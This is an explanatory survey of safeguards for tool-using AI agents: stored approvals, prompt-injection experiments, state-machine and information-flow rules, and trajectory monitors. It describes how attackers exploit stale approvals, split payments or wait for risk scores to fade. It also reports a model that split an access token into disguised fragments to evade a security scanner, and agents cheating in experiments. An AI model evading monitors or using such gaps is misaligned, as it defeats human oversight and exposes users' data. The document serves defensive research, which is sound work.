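*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eight coding agents to find what each stores when a user approves an action. Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode can turn an approval into a lasting rule that allows later actions. Cline and Continue rely on general settings, OpenHands keeps an approval only for one conversation, and Aider stores refusals.

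The lasting rules differ greatly in breadth. Suppose a user permanently approves the command `python3 runner.py`, which runs a script:

| Agent | What it stores | What it then allows without asking | Exposure after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool (the shell) | Any shell command | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The first word, `python3` | Any Python script | 84% |
| Codex | The opening words, `python3 runner.py` | That script with any further options | 12% |
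| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command in the same project | 11% |

The last column is a measure of how much permission builds up through ordinary use:

exposure = P(allowed after *h* tasks | not allowed with no history)

Goose reached 100% after one task, while Gemini CLI rose from 12% after one task to 44% after two. Codex and OpenCode ended with nearly the same percentage, although matching the exact command sounds much stricter. Codex's rules also apply in every project on the computer, and they don't record the task or the user's reason for the approval.

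### How old approvals help an attacker

Zhang and colleagues then ran 508 simulated cases in which planted text urged an agent to take a harmful action. In one condition, the harness held no approvals from earlier tasks. In the others, it held approvals from up to 64 ordinary tasks, which the researchers had chosen without checking whether they would help the attack. They split the attack success rate into three factors:

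P(success) = P(attempt) × P(no question | attempt) × P(success | no question)

For GPT-4.1 with 64 earlier tasks, this gives 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or 27.9%. Without earlier approvals, the middle factor is zero, so the result is zero. The model attempted the harmful action about as often without earlier approvals (36.8%) as with them (40.8%), so the increase came from the harness no longer requesting approval.

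The largest increase, 35.1 percentage points, occurred with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the broadest grant. For the office assistant, that grant would cover any email to anyone. A narrower grant might cover email to anyone at the agency, and the narrowest might cover email to a single address there. The table shows attack success after 64 tasks for each breadth of grant.

| Model | Whole tool | Group, such as one company | Exact recipient, account or file |
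|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama and Claude rarely attempted the harmful action, so old approvals gave the attacker almost nothing to exploit. For the other models, narrow approvals removed most of the risk. Some remained because the same address or account can serve both an innocent task and a harmful one. The manager's approval was the narrowest kind, but it still let the customer records through.

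The harness withheld every action that lacked a grant, so the simulation also assumes that asking the user always stops the attack, when a real user might have said yes.

A second experiment tested working installations of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose in 55 cases. The approved action stayed the same, but something it depended on had changed, such as the program it called or the contents of a script. Stored approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 points. Codex's narrower rules limited the increase, but they could not detect a changed script. In the two cases with a changed script, attack success rose by 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose.

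### What a new check has to compare

Revalidation compares the action an agent is about to take with the conditions under which someone approved it. For the email to the agency, those conditions had changed in several ways:

| What to compare | Day 10, when the manager approved | Day 20, when the assistant acts |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Show the agency the regional totals | Send the quarterly report to its usual readers |
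| The exact arguments | One recipient and a chart | Several recipients and a report with an appendix |
| The contents of the attachment | Totals | Rows of customer records |
| The constraints in force | No customer data may leave the company | The same rule, although the assistant's context no longer contains it |
| What the agent has read or done | Calculated totals from the records | Copied the records into the appendix |

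The harness had stored only the agency's address, which it could not use to detect any of these changes. To check the constraint, it would also need a copy of the rule outside the summary, which constraint pinning provides.

A file can change while its name stays the same, so the arguments and the contents need separate comparisons. A harness can detect a changed file by storing a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, when the user approves the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a similar problem with command approvals, where a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that many safeguards inspect only a tool's arguments and cannot control what a program started by the tool does next.

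Running the original step-level check again would not have stopped the leak. The scan on day 20 found no names or card numbers, and a second scan would have found none either. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives a clearer example. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, then runs exactly the same upload command again. A check of the command alone can't distinguish the two uploads, even if it is repeated before each one.

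### A rule with a memory

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a violation. A violation of such a rule must occur within a single run, at a definite step, and nothing later in the run can repair it. Basin et al. (2012) note that access rules based on history belong to this class.

Schneider expressed these rules as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a list of the steps permitted in each state and the states they lead to. If the program's next step isn't listed for the current state, the monitor stops the program. His simplest example has two states and forbids sending anything after reading a file. For the office assistant, this rule would block even the harmless chart.

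A third state makes the rule usable. Suppose that once the assistant has read customer records, every email to an outsider needs its own approval:

| Current state | Assistant reads customer records | Manager approves one exact email | Assistant tries to email an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unread** (the starting state) | Move to Read | Stay in Unread | Send it |
| **Read** | Stay in Read | Move to Approved | Stop and ask the manager |
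| **Approved** | Stay in Approved | Stay, with the new email as the approved one | Send it and return to Read if it is the approved email; otherwise stop and ask |

Other actions leave the state unchanged. The office assistant's run would now go like this:

| Day | What happens | Verdict | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads the customer records | Allow | Read |
| 6 | The harness compacts the history | No effect on the rule | Read |
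| 9 | The assistant stores the note about sharing results | Allow | Read |
| 10 | It tries to email the chart to the agency | Stop and ask | Read |
| 10 | The manager approves that email | Record its recipient and contents | Approved |
| 10 | The assistant sends it | Allow | Read |
| 20 | It tries to email the report and appendix to colleagues and the agency | Stop and ask | Read |

Compaction makes no difference because the harness stores the state outside the model's context. The approval on day 10 covers one email, so it can't authorise the email on day 20.

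The Approved state has to record which email the manager approved, and a separate state for every possible email would be impractical. *Trident* (2026) instead gives the automaton registers, which store values such as a recipient, and guards, which compare the next tool call with those values. *LEANGUARD* (2026) gives two other rules that depend on the run's history: an agent may change a resource only after reading it, and it may make a certain change only once, even if it retries after an unclear response. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) similarly adds each proposed call to the run so far and checks whether the result still satisfies the rules.

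### Labels that travel with the data

The state machine asks the same question about a harmless chart and a file of customer records. Information-flow control can distinguish them by attaching a sensitivity label to each piece of data and carrying it along as the data moves. In Tether, the basic rules are:

- **Reading:** agent's label = the higher of the agent's label and the file's label
- **Writing:** file's label = the higher of the file's label and the agent's label
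- **Copying:** copy's label = the higher of the original's label and the destination folder's label

If the customer database is Sensitive, the working file the assistant copies from it is too, and so is any appendix copied from that file. A rule that only Public files may go to outsiders would therefore stop the email on day 20, however many copies the assistant had made in between.

The assistant's own label depends on whether it reads the records into its context. If it only copies them with a command, its label stays Public. If it reads them, its label becomes Sensitive, and none of these rules lowers it again. Everything the assistant writes after that, even a thank-you note to the agency, would be Sensitive.

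Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, applies these labels by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system, recording what it does, and keeping the changes only if the rules permit them. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. In tests on two sets of coding-agent runs, it blocked every attack that it could trace, but wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The 100% blocking rate excludes attacks through databases or background programs that Tether can't trace in detail, as well as harmful actions that break no rule about data or access.

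A monitor of this kind cannot avoid some false alarms. Schneider shows that no monitor watching a single run can enforce exactly the rule that information must not flow from one place to another. Whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless runs.

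For example, the assistant computed the chart of totals from Sensitive records, so the chart would also be Sensitive and the monitor would block it. The company could make an exception by trusting one program to calculate totals and marking its output Public. But if a region has only one customer, its total reveals exactly what that customer bought, so the program would also have to withhold totals for very small groups.

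Another defence, CaMeL, separates the plan for an agent's actions from the data those actions handle. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), this prevents untrusted text from determining what a tool may do. Progent has a model write a list of permitted tools and arguments based on the user's current task. When Zhang and colleagues used Progent in their simulation, the attack success rate fell to 0.9% or less for every model, mainly because old approvals no longer counted. But Progent's rules apply to the current call, not the run's history. On day 20, the result would depend on whether the model took "everyone who usually gets the results" to include the agency.

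### Delays and blocked work

Asking for approval holds up the work until someone answers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found that four of the five harnesses tested would wait indefinitely for an approval. If the manager were away on day 20, even colleagues inside the company would not get the report until the manager returned, unless the harness could send their copies separately.

Rules based on history can also block much legitimate work, especially when the harness has recorded too little of that history. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules on recorded runs, including one that a deletion or payment must follow an approval. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

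The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules treated every payment as unapproved. In effect, the rules were just a list of risky actions, and a simple keyword filter would have given the same verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues had more success with rules that checked where a value, such as a payment's recipient, had come from. But an attacker could suppress 94% to 99% of the alarms from a simple version of these rules by planting one line in text the agent read. Requiring the value to come from the lookup that was supposed to supply it fixed the problem without adding false alarms.

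### People who approve without reading

A permission prompt protects users only if they consider it before approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

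The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who answered more than 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automated alternative that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a catch rate this low is hard to dismiss. If the same rate applied to the simulated attacks on stored approvals, asking the user every time would stop only about one in seven of the harmful actions that the old approvals let through.

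Frequent prompts also encourage people to give the standing approvals that cause the problem. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported failures. In 80 of those reports, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A harness that widens an agent's permissions after many approvals could therefore be responding to the user's tiredness.

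People do seem to pay attention to some approval requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give more context and come up less often than permission requests, although users may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

An automated reviewer can also wrongly treat an old approval as covering a new action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges risky actions from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. An early version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something earlier in the session, such as approval of a similar action, as consent. Auto mode also ignores stored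 rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because actions allowed by those rules would otherwise skip the classifier.

### When an approval should end

The simplest limit on a grant is an expiry date. A grant that expired after a week would have made the harness ask the manager again on day 20, but one that lasted a month would not. Time is a poor guide to whether circumstances have changed, since the manager could have asked for the full report an hour after approving the chart. Still, an expiry date would stop forgotten permissions from lasting forever. *Always-On Agents* found that the research it surveyed had mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them or letting them lapse.

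Binding each approval to one task is stricter. Zhang and colleagues tested this using part of a system called PAuth, and the attack success rate fell to zero for every model. This result follows from the design, because every harmful action in the test lay outside the user's current task and approvals from earlier tasks no longer counted. However, the user must approve the same legitimate action again in every new task, which brings back the prompts that stored approvals were meant to remove.

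*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) ties each permission to one part of a task. In one example, a coding agent changes a file and then needs to edit a related one. The paper's monitor, Portico, grants access to the second file and withdraws it when the tests pass. The signal that ends a permission has to come from a source the agent can't fake, such as tests that the monitor ran itself, so the agent's own claim to have finished has no effect. Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended, while a version without withdrawal allowed all ten. The two versions were equally successful at the tasks.

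The experiment shows that withdrawing permissions works, but it does not measure how often agents reuse old ones in practice. Someone also has to write a contract for each task, stating what the agent may need and when the need ends, and Portico will enforce any mistakes in it. If several actions can run at once, the monitor must check the permission again immediately before each one takes effect, in case the permission has ended since the last check.

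Soto proposes asking for approval again when the task changes. This would produce fewer questions than asking about every action, but the system has to recognise the change. Sending the quarterly report on day 20 could easily look like part of the office assistant's usual job, even though the report's contents were very different from the chart the manager had approved.

Zhang and colleagues recommend storing the conditions that mattered when the user gave an approval, and asking again only if one of them changes. Nobody has yet found a general way to identify those conditions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests a related design, in which each approval covers one exact effect, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain account. In tests with simulated users, agents completed all 97 harmless tasks, asking an average of 0.75 questions per task. But approving effects one at a time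 can miss their combined effect. When the policy allowed small payments without asking, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time. Adding a limit on the total over a period stopped all of these attacks.

If the approval covered only charts of regional totals, the agency's weekly chart would go through without a new request, but the appendix on day 20 would require one. Because such requests would be rare, the manager would be more likely to read it, particularly if it said that customer records had been added. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. When a standing rule already prohibits an action, the harness should refuse it without asking. On day 1 the manager had ruled out sending customer data outside the company, so the harness should have refused to send the appendix.

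## Judging the whole run while it happens

The state machine that would have stopped the office assistant's email enforces a rule someone wrote in advance. A trajectory-level monitor can also look for harm that no written rule describes. It is a separate program, usually a trained model, that receives the user's request, the record of the run so far and often the agent's proposed next action. It computes a risk score from these and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

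A monitor that runs before each action can prevent harm, one that runs after each action can limit it, and one that runs at the end can only report it. On day 20, only a check before the email went out could have kept the records inside the company.

The monitor also needs its own copy of the history, because the compacted context that the assistant reads no longer contains the manager's rule. But a full record isn't enough by itself. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues gave a small, untrained monitor the full record, most chained attacks still succeeded. Three recent designs process the record in different ways.

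### Compressing the run into a risk summary

TRACE, the system by Hong and colleagues, processes a run twice. A first model, the compressor, reads the whole record followed by 16 trained placeholder tokens. Its internal values at those 16 positions form a compact summary of the risk signals, a set of numbers that people can't read. A second model, the reader, then processes the full record with this summary attached and computes the probability that the run was unsafe. The compressor selects what to keep with the whole run available, whereas a monitor that updates its notes step by step has to select before it is clear what will matter.

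Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with four alternatives on three sets of labelled records, using four base models. TRACE was the most accurate in all twelve combinations, by up to 12.6 percentage points over the next best, though its lead was often much smaller. With Qwen3-8B, TRACE scored 91.6% on ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 agent records, compared with 83.1% for the strongest alternative, but it led by only about one point on the other two sets.

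In another test, they lengthened 200 examples in stages to more than 8,000 words. TRACE's score fell only from about 79% to 76%, while the score of a monitor that keeps a running text memory fell from 78% to 55%. The most relevant paragraphs always came first, so the test measured how well the monitors handle padding but did not show whether TRACE can connect clues scattered through a long run.

The main tests don't include a false-alarm rate. In supplementary tests on a synthetic set called Pre-Ex-Bench, between 66% and 94% of TRACE's alarms were correct, depending on the base model. On another set, TRACE wrongly flagged a run in which a user asked for a rule to switch off his own home security system when his phone joined the Wi-Fi. It also missed a case resembling the office assistant's leak, in which an agent looked up all patients with Huntington's disease and emailed the list to a doctor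 without checking that the transfer was permitted. Hong and colleagues suggest that TRACE missed it because a search followed by an email looks like routine work.

TRACE judges records of finished runs, and Hong and colleagues leave judging runs in progress to future work. At best, TRACE would have reported the office assistant's leak after the email was sent.

### Reading risk from a second model

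Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, built a monitor that gives a score at every action. A second language model, the observer, reads the record as it grows, and the monitor works from the observer's internal states. These reflect how the observer represents the text of the run, so they are not a window into the agent's own reasoning. TRACES compares each state with eight patterns learned from earlier runs. A small network then carries the result forward from step to step and computes

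qₜ = P(the whole run is unsafe | steps 1 to t)

Because the training data had only one label per run, Li and colleagues trained the monitor to keep the score low throughout safe runs and let it rise towards the end of unsafe ones.

The main test of TRACES used ATBench, a set of 1,000 synthetic runs, about half of them unsafe, with an average of nine turns. With Llama 3.1 8B as the observer, TRACES classified 85.5% of complete runs correctly, compared with 82.5% for the best alternative. It raised an alarm before the last step in 41.4% of unsafe runs, and 75.9% of its early alarms were correct. These rates work out to 41 correct early alarms and 13 false ones in the 200 test runs, so about 13% of safe runs set off an early alarm.

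It is easy to make a monitor warn early more often if more false alarms are acceptable. When Li and colleagues trained a variant to treat every step of an unsafe run as unsafe, it warned early in 86.9% of unsafe runs, but only 56.6% of its early alarms were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The pattern most strongly linked to unsafe runs was an agent that kept working after a tool returned an irrelevant web page. Irrelevant pages are seldom dangerous, so this link may partly reflect how the synthetic runs were made. But a version trained only on ATBench remained competitive on two other datasets, so at least some of what it learned was more general.

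One of the misses was a clear case of cumulative failure. An executive told the agent to ignore credit limits, and the agent ran repeated audits, paid for image searches, generated 10,000 synthetic profiles and rendered an elaborate visualisation. The score stayed low throughout because no single call looked dangerous. In one false alarm, the score jumped when an agent took the precaution of confirming a supplier's payment details before sending an invoice reminder.

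### Predicting the result of the next action

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks each action before the agent takes it. Its monitor keeps a fixed-size numerical state representing the run so far. It predicts the state after each proposed action and computes two scores from that prediction. The first estimates whether the action itself would cause harm, and the second measures signs that harm is up to three steps away. The monitor blocks the action if the first score is high, and puts it on hold if a combined score that also includes recent steps is high.

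Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on the simulated workplace runs from *SAFETYDRIFT*, then tested it on other runs from that set and on three unfamiliar sets. They trained TRACES on the same data for comparison.

| Test set | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | TRACES: unsafe runs caught | TRACES: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (used in training) | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.3% | 33.3% |
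| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 16.2% | 21.8% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 72.8% | 36.1% |

The first row is weak evidence. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so the 3.7% is probably a single false alarm. On these runs, the type of task also predicts violations about as well as a monitor does. The other rows are more informative because Lin and colleagues kept the same thresholds. DreamGuard's false-alarm rate was roughly three to eight times higher in those rows, and on Agent Security Bench, TRACES flagged a larger share of safe runs than of unsafe ones. Both monitors evidently need training or recalibration for the kind of work they will be used on.

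Lin and colleagues tested each monitor live on an agent running on GPT-5.1, using 48 harmful cases and 52 harmless ones. Without a monitor, the agent stayed safe in 9 of the harmful cases and completed 49 of the harmless ones. With DreamGuard, it stayed safe in 35 and completed 47. The next best monitor did nearly as well, with 32 and 47.

DreamGuard is also fast, taking about 25 milliseconds per check. Over 10,000 actions, that adds about four minutes. GuardAgent, a monitor that reasons in text, took over six seconds per check, which would add more than 17 hours. But the runs in all these test sets are short, typically five to nine turns, so the results provide little evidence about work that lasts for hours.

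### When the monitor resets and the memory doesn't

Memories, files and unfinished tasks carry over from one run to the next, but a typical monitor starts each run with a blank state. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker can therefore make progress across runs.

Suppose that on Monday the manager approves sending the agency a price list, then withdraws the approval in Tuesday's session. On Thursday, the agency asks for the list and cites Monday's approval. A monitor that resets between runs no longer has a record of the withdrawal. Keeping its state between runs would solve the problem.

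Now suppose the manager withdrew the approval in a separate company system that the monitor can't read. A longer memory wouldn't help, because the monitor never received the information. Wu and colleagues prove a general result about this second case. Let Vᵢ be everything the monitor receives in run i, including any memories the agent retrieves. The condition is that the whole sequence V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on has the same probability distribution in attacked and normal deployments. It then follows that

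P(alarm | attack) = P(alarm | normal)

*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that a monitor must give identical records the same verdict, and this extends that point to probabilities. A monitor that caught 95% of such attacks would also raise an alarm in 95% of normal deployments, no matter how capable its underlying model was.

The condition is strict, and resetting the monitor isn't enough to meet it. If Thursday's session retrieves a note about the withdrawal, the inputs differ and a good monitor could notice. When the condition does hold, the monitor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the company's record of withdrawn approvals. It must also check that record before the email goes out, because the theorem covers detection, not prevention.

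### Why a fading score forgets

One obvious repair is to carry the risk score from run to run and let it fade, so that old suspicions don't restrict the agent forever. A simple version is

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γ × Ξᵢ₋₁)

Here Ξᵢ is the score after run i, rᵢ is the new evidence of risk in that run, and γ is the fraction of the old score that survives. Suppose γ is 0.7, a warning sets the score to 0.8, and the harness blocks sensitive tasks while the score is at least 0.5:

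| Quiet runs since the warning | Score | Sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Blocked |
| 1 | 0.56 | Blocked |
| 2 | 0.39 | Allowed |
| 4 | 0.19 | Allowed |

An attacker only has to wait for two quiet runs. In a test with these settings, no attacks succeeded after one quiet run, but 97% succeeded after two. Slower fading only lengthens the wait. With γ at 0.99, the attacker has to wait for 47 quiet runs, which would take less than ten days with an assistant that starts five sessions a day.

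LoopHarness, the system that Wu and colleagues propose, permanently stops the score from fading once the agent's work has broken a definite rule, such as through a task with a forged source, an altered memory or the return of a rejected request. It does this by setting γ to 1. Suspicion alone doesn't stop the fading, so an attacker who breaks none of these rules can still wait for the score to fall.

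### A limit that doesn't grow with the number of runs

LoopHarness also checks the source of new tasks, protects stored memory against tampering, has a different model verify each run's result, and halts the agent when it exhausts a budget of suspicious actions. Under certain assumptions, these measures limit the expected damage:

E[U] ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ

- **U** is the number of unauthorised irreversible actions, such as emails or payments, over the whole deployment, and **E[U]** is its expected value.
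- **B** is the budget, the number of rule-breaking or otherwise suspicious irreversible actions that triggers a halt.
- **m** is the largest number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one run.
- **δ** is the lowest probability that the verifying model catches a run containing an unauthorised action that the written rules accept.

The first part, B + m − 1, covers actions that the rules can recognise as unauthorised. The count can be B − 1 after one check, and the agent can take at most m more actions before the next. The second part covers actions that the rules accept. If the verifier catches each such run with probability at least δ, then on average at most 1/δ such runs occur before it halts the agent, each with up to m actions.

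With B at 3, m at 2 and δ at 0.5, the limit is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 8 violations, whether the agent completes ten runs or 10,000. If every run carried a constant risk, violations would keep accumulating as the agent completed more runs. Eight is still a lot if each violation is a leaked customer list, and the limit is 2 even when B, m and δ are all 1.

The office assistant's leak would probably fall under the second part. If the written rules let the assistant email the agency, the email on day 20 would comply with them, and the outcome would depend on δ. Wu and colleagues did not measure δ directly. They describe this remaining risk as the gap between what an operator declared and what they intended.

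LoopHarness was tested on 200 harmless tasks from an existing benchmark, arranged in sequences of ten, and on five attacks. Each attack broke a rule that one part of the system was designed to check.

| What the attack does | Part that checks for it | Success against the full system | Success without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmits a rejected task with an approval older than the rejection | Task intake | 0% | 97.5% |
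| Alters stored memory after a crash | Memory protection | 0% | 96.0% |
| Makes a false claim about what the tools did | Result verification | 0% | 97.5% |
| Waits after a warning, then submits a sensitive task | Non-fading score | 0% | 97.0% |
| Resubmits a task that is already finished | Budget and task limits | 0.5% | 97.0% |

Overall, 0.1% of attacks succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against the five weaker configurations. LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the target tasks in clean runs, almost the same as the 97.4% completed without a defence. These results confirm that each part works as intended, but they don't measure protection against unfamiliar attacks, because the weaker configurations lacked the records that reveal these violations. Wu and colleagues also used only one combination of models and one random seed.

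A second test used attacks that leave evidence within a run, and LoopHarness stopped them all. With only a defence that resets, 2.9% succeeded within five tasks and 6.2% within ten, but the figure was still 6.2% after 20. A constant risk per task would have produced about 12% after 20 tasks, so the risk did not keep compounding in this test. One likely reason is that a consistent defence blocks the same attack each time.

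### An agent flagged by mistake

A score that never fades also makes mistakes permanent. Wu and colleagues simulated an attacker whose only aim was to trigger the permanent flag. Afterwards, LoopHarness left at least one task incomplete in every otherwise clean sequence, though it may have completed others. The system also recorded no forced halts in this test, so the restriction could persist without the operator getting the alert that a halt would trigger.

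An honest agent would be in the same position after a false flag. LoopHarness did not wrongly halt any ordinary clean sequences, but a long deployment gives it many more chances to make an error. If each run had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, an assistant that ran once a day would have a 31% chance of at least one within a year.

The tested version has no way to clear a flag. Wu and colleagues recommend adding one that requires verified authorisation and applies only to a specific scope. For example, the manager might review the flagged event and restore the office assistant's access to the supplier list but not to customer records. The decision, like a change to a pinned rule, would have to reach the harness through a trusted channel.

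### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI introduced a trajectory-level monitor after the incidents with its long-running model, which it described in July 2026. In one incident, the model split an access token into two disguised fragments to evade the security scanner, then reassembled them when the program ran. A check for whole tokens could not catch this, but the sequence of actions made the model's purpose clear.

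The monitor reviews the run in progress for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the actions and let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the model to remember them better and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer.

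OpenAI published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate from its replay of past incidents. The model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay, which makes the results harder to interpret. One of the low-severity actions the safeguards missed was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI calls the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, which suggests unnecessary pauses were a practical problem.

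### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful runs while raising false alarms on 5% of safe ones. Among 100,000 runs:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Safe | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

About 98% of the alarms are false (4,995 of 5,090). The monitor is fairly accurate, but safe runs are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than real detections. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. At DreamGuard's rates on ASSE-Security, over 99% of alarms would be false.

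The rate of one harmful run in 1,000 is an assumption. If one run in ten were harmful, about 68% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Many test sets contain roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, so the share of alarms that are correct on those sets is a poor guide to ordinary use.

Longer runs can make false alarms more likely. DreamGuard sets its threshold from the highest score in each safe calibration run, and those runs were short. A run with thousands of actions has many more chances to exceed the same threshold by accident.

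If an alarm pauses an overnight run at one in the morning, the agent may wait eight hours for someone to dismiss it. A company with 1,000 runs a day would have about 50 false alarms and roughly one real one. Reviewers who rarely find anything wrong may start dismissing alarms without reading them, as people do with permission prompts.

Requiring a second monitor to agree before raising an alarm would cut the alarms from 5,090 to about 340, if the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently. Of those 340 alarms, 73% would be false. Detection would also fall from 95% to about 90%. Two monitors trained on similar data would probably share many mistakes, so the number of alarms would fall by less.

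Even an alarm that is usually false can justify a pause. If about 2% of alarms are real, stopping is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than about 50 times as bad as the delay. Holding an email with customer records for an hour easily passes that test, but stopping a whole night's work over a suspicious file name probably doesn't. The harness can also pause only the suspect action. On day 20, it could have held the agency's copy for the manager to review and sent the report to colleagues straight away.

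## Auditing the intermediate steps

Suppose nothing stopped the email on day 20. The quarterly report is accurate, the manager's colleagues have it, and the task looks like a success. The harness's list of blocked actions is empty because every action passed its checks. Someone who reviewed only the result and the blocked actions would find nothing wrong.

A long list of blocked actions is hard to interpret. It may come from a strict harness or from an agent that keeps trying forbidden things, and it leaves out the actions that the checks allowed. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore scores agents on their recorded actions and on the state they leave a project in. Its results show that refusing unsafe requests isn't enough, because an agent can also do damage while carrying out a legitimate one.

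### What the records have to contain

An auditor needs five kinds of record to explain how the office assistant's run went wrong:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every action with its exact arguments | The email on day 20 went to the agency and had an appendix |
| The context the model had at each action | The manager's rule was missing on day 20 |
| Each summary beside the text it replaced | The rule disappeared on day 6 |
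| Each memory write and retrieval, with its source | The note came from the manager's remark, or from the agency |
| Each approval with the task and content it covered | The manager had approved a chart of totals |

Published guidance recommends much of this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists memory updates and permission checks among the events to log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the instruction behind each action and the action's approval status. The context and the summaries are probably the easiest records to lose, because a harness that stores only its current history overwrites the earlier versions each time it compacts.

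### An audit of the office assistant's run

In week six, someone at the agency asks the manager about a customer's account number, and the company starts an audit. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends that auditors specify the rule in question, the actions and period covered, the records that would decide the matter, and who wrote each record before anyone opens a log. The question here is whether the assistant sent customer data outside the company during its first three weeks.

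The auditor starts from the harm and works backwards. The mail server's log shows that an email with an attachment went to the agency on day 20. The appendix in that attachment matches the working file, which came from the customer database on day 1. After tracing the data's path, the auditor looks for the last point at which each safeguard held.

| Safeguard | Last point at which it held | What changed |
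|---|---|---|
| The manager's rule | Day 6, just before compaction | The summary omitted it |
| The assistant's idea of who gets the results | Day 9, before it stored the note | The note made the agency look like a usual recipient |
| The approval prompt | Day 10, when the harness asked the manager | "Always allow" turned it off for the agency's address |
| The scan for names and card numbers | It ran as designed on day 20 | Nothing, because it never covered account numbers or orders |

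This table lists candidate causes but doesn't establish that any of them made a difference. The assistant might have attached the records even if the rule had been in its context. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, agents began to cheat before compaction removed the rules against it.

### Testing a cause by replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished run cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They want investigators to restore the agent and its environment to a saved point, change one thing in the agent's history and let the agent continue. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* reports "history error accumulation", but by this standard the label only describes a pattern, because a model assigned it after reading finished runs and nobody resumed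 a run to test it.

They distinguish four kinds of change, each of which has a use in the audit:

| Change to the history | In the office assistant's run |
|---|---|
| Repair an error | Put the manager's rule back into the summary |
| Change the stated source of the same text | Label the note as the agency's claim |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the note with one about office hours |
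| Insert an error where there was none | Give the faulty summary to an assistant whose run went well |

The neutral text separates the effect of the note's content from the effect of the context's length.

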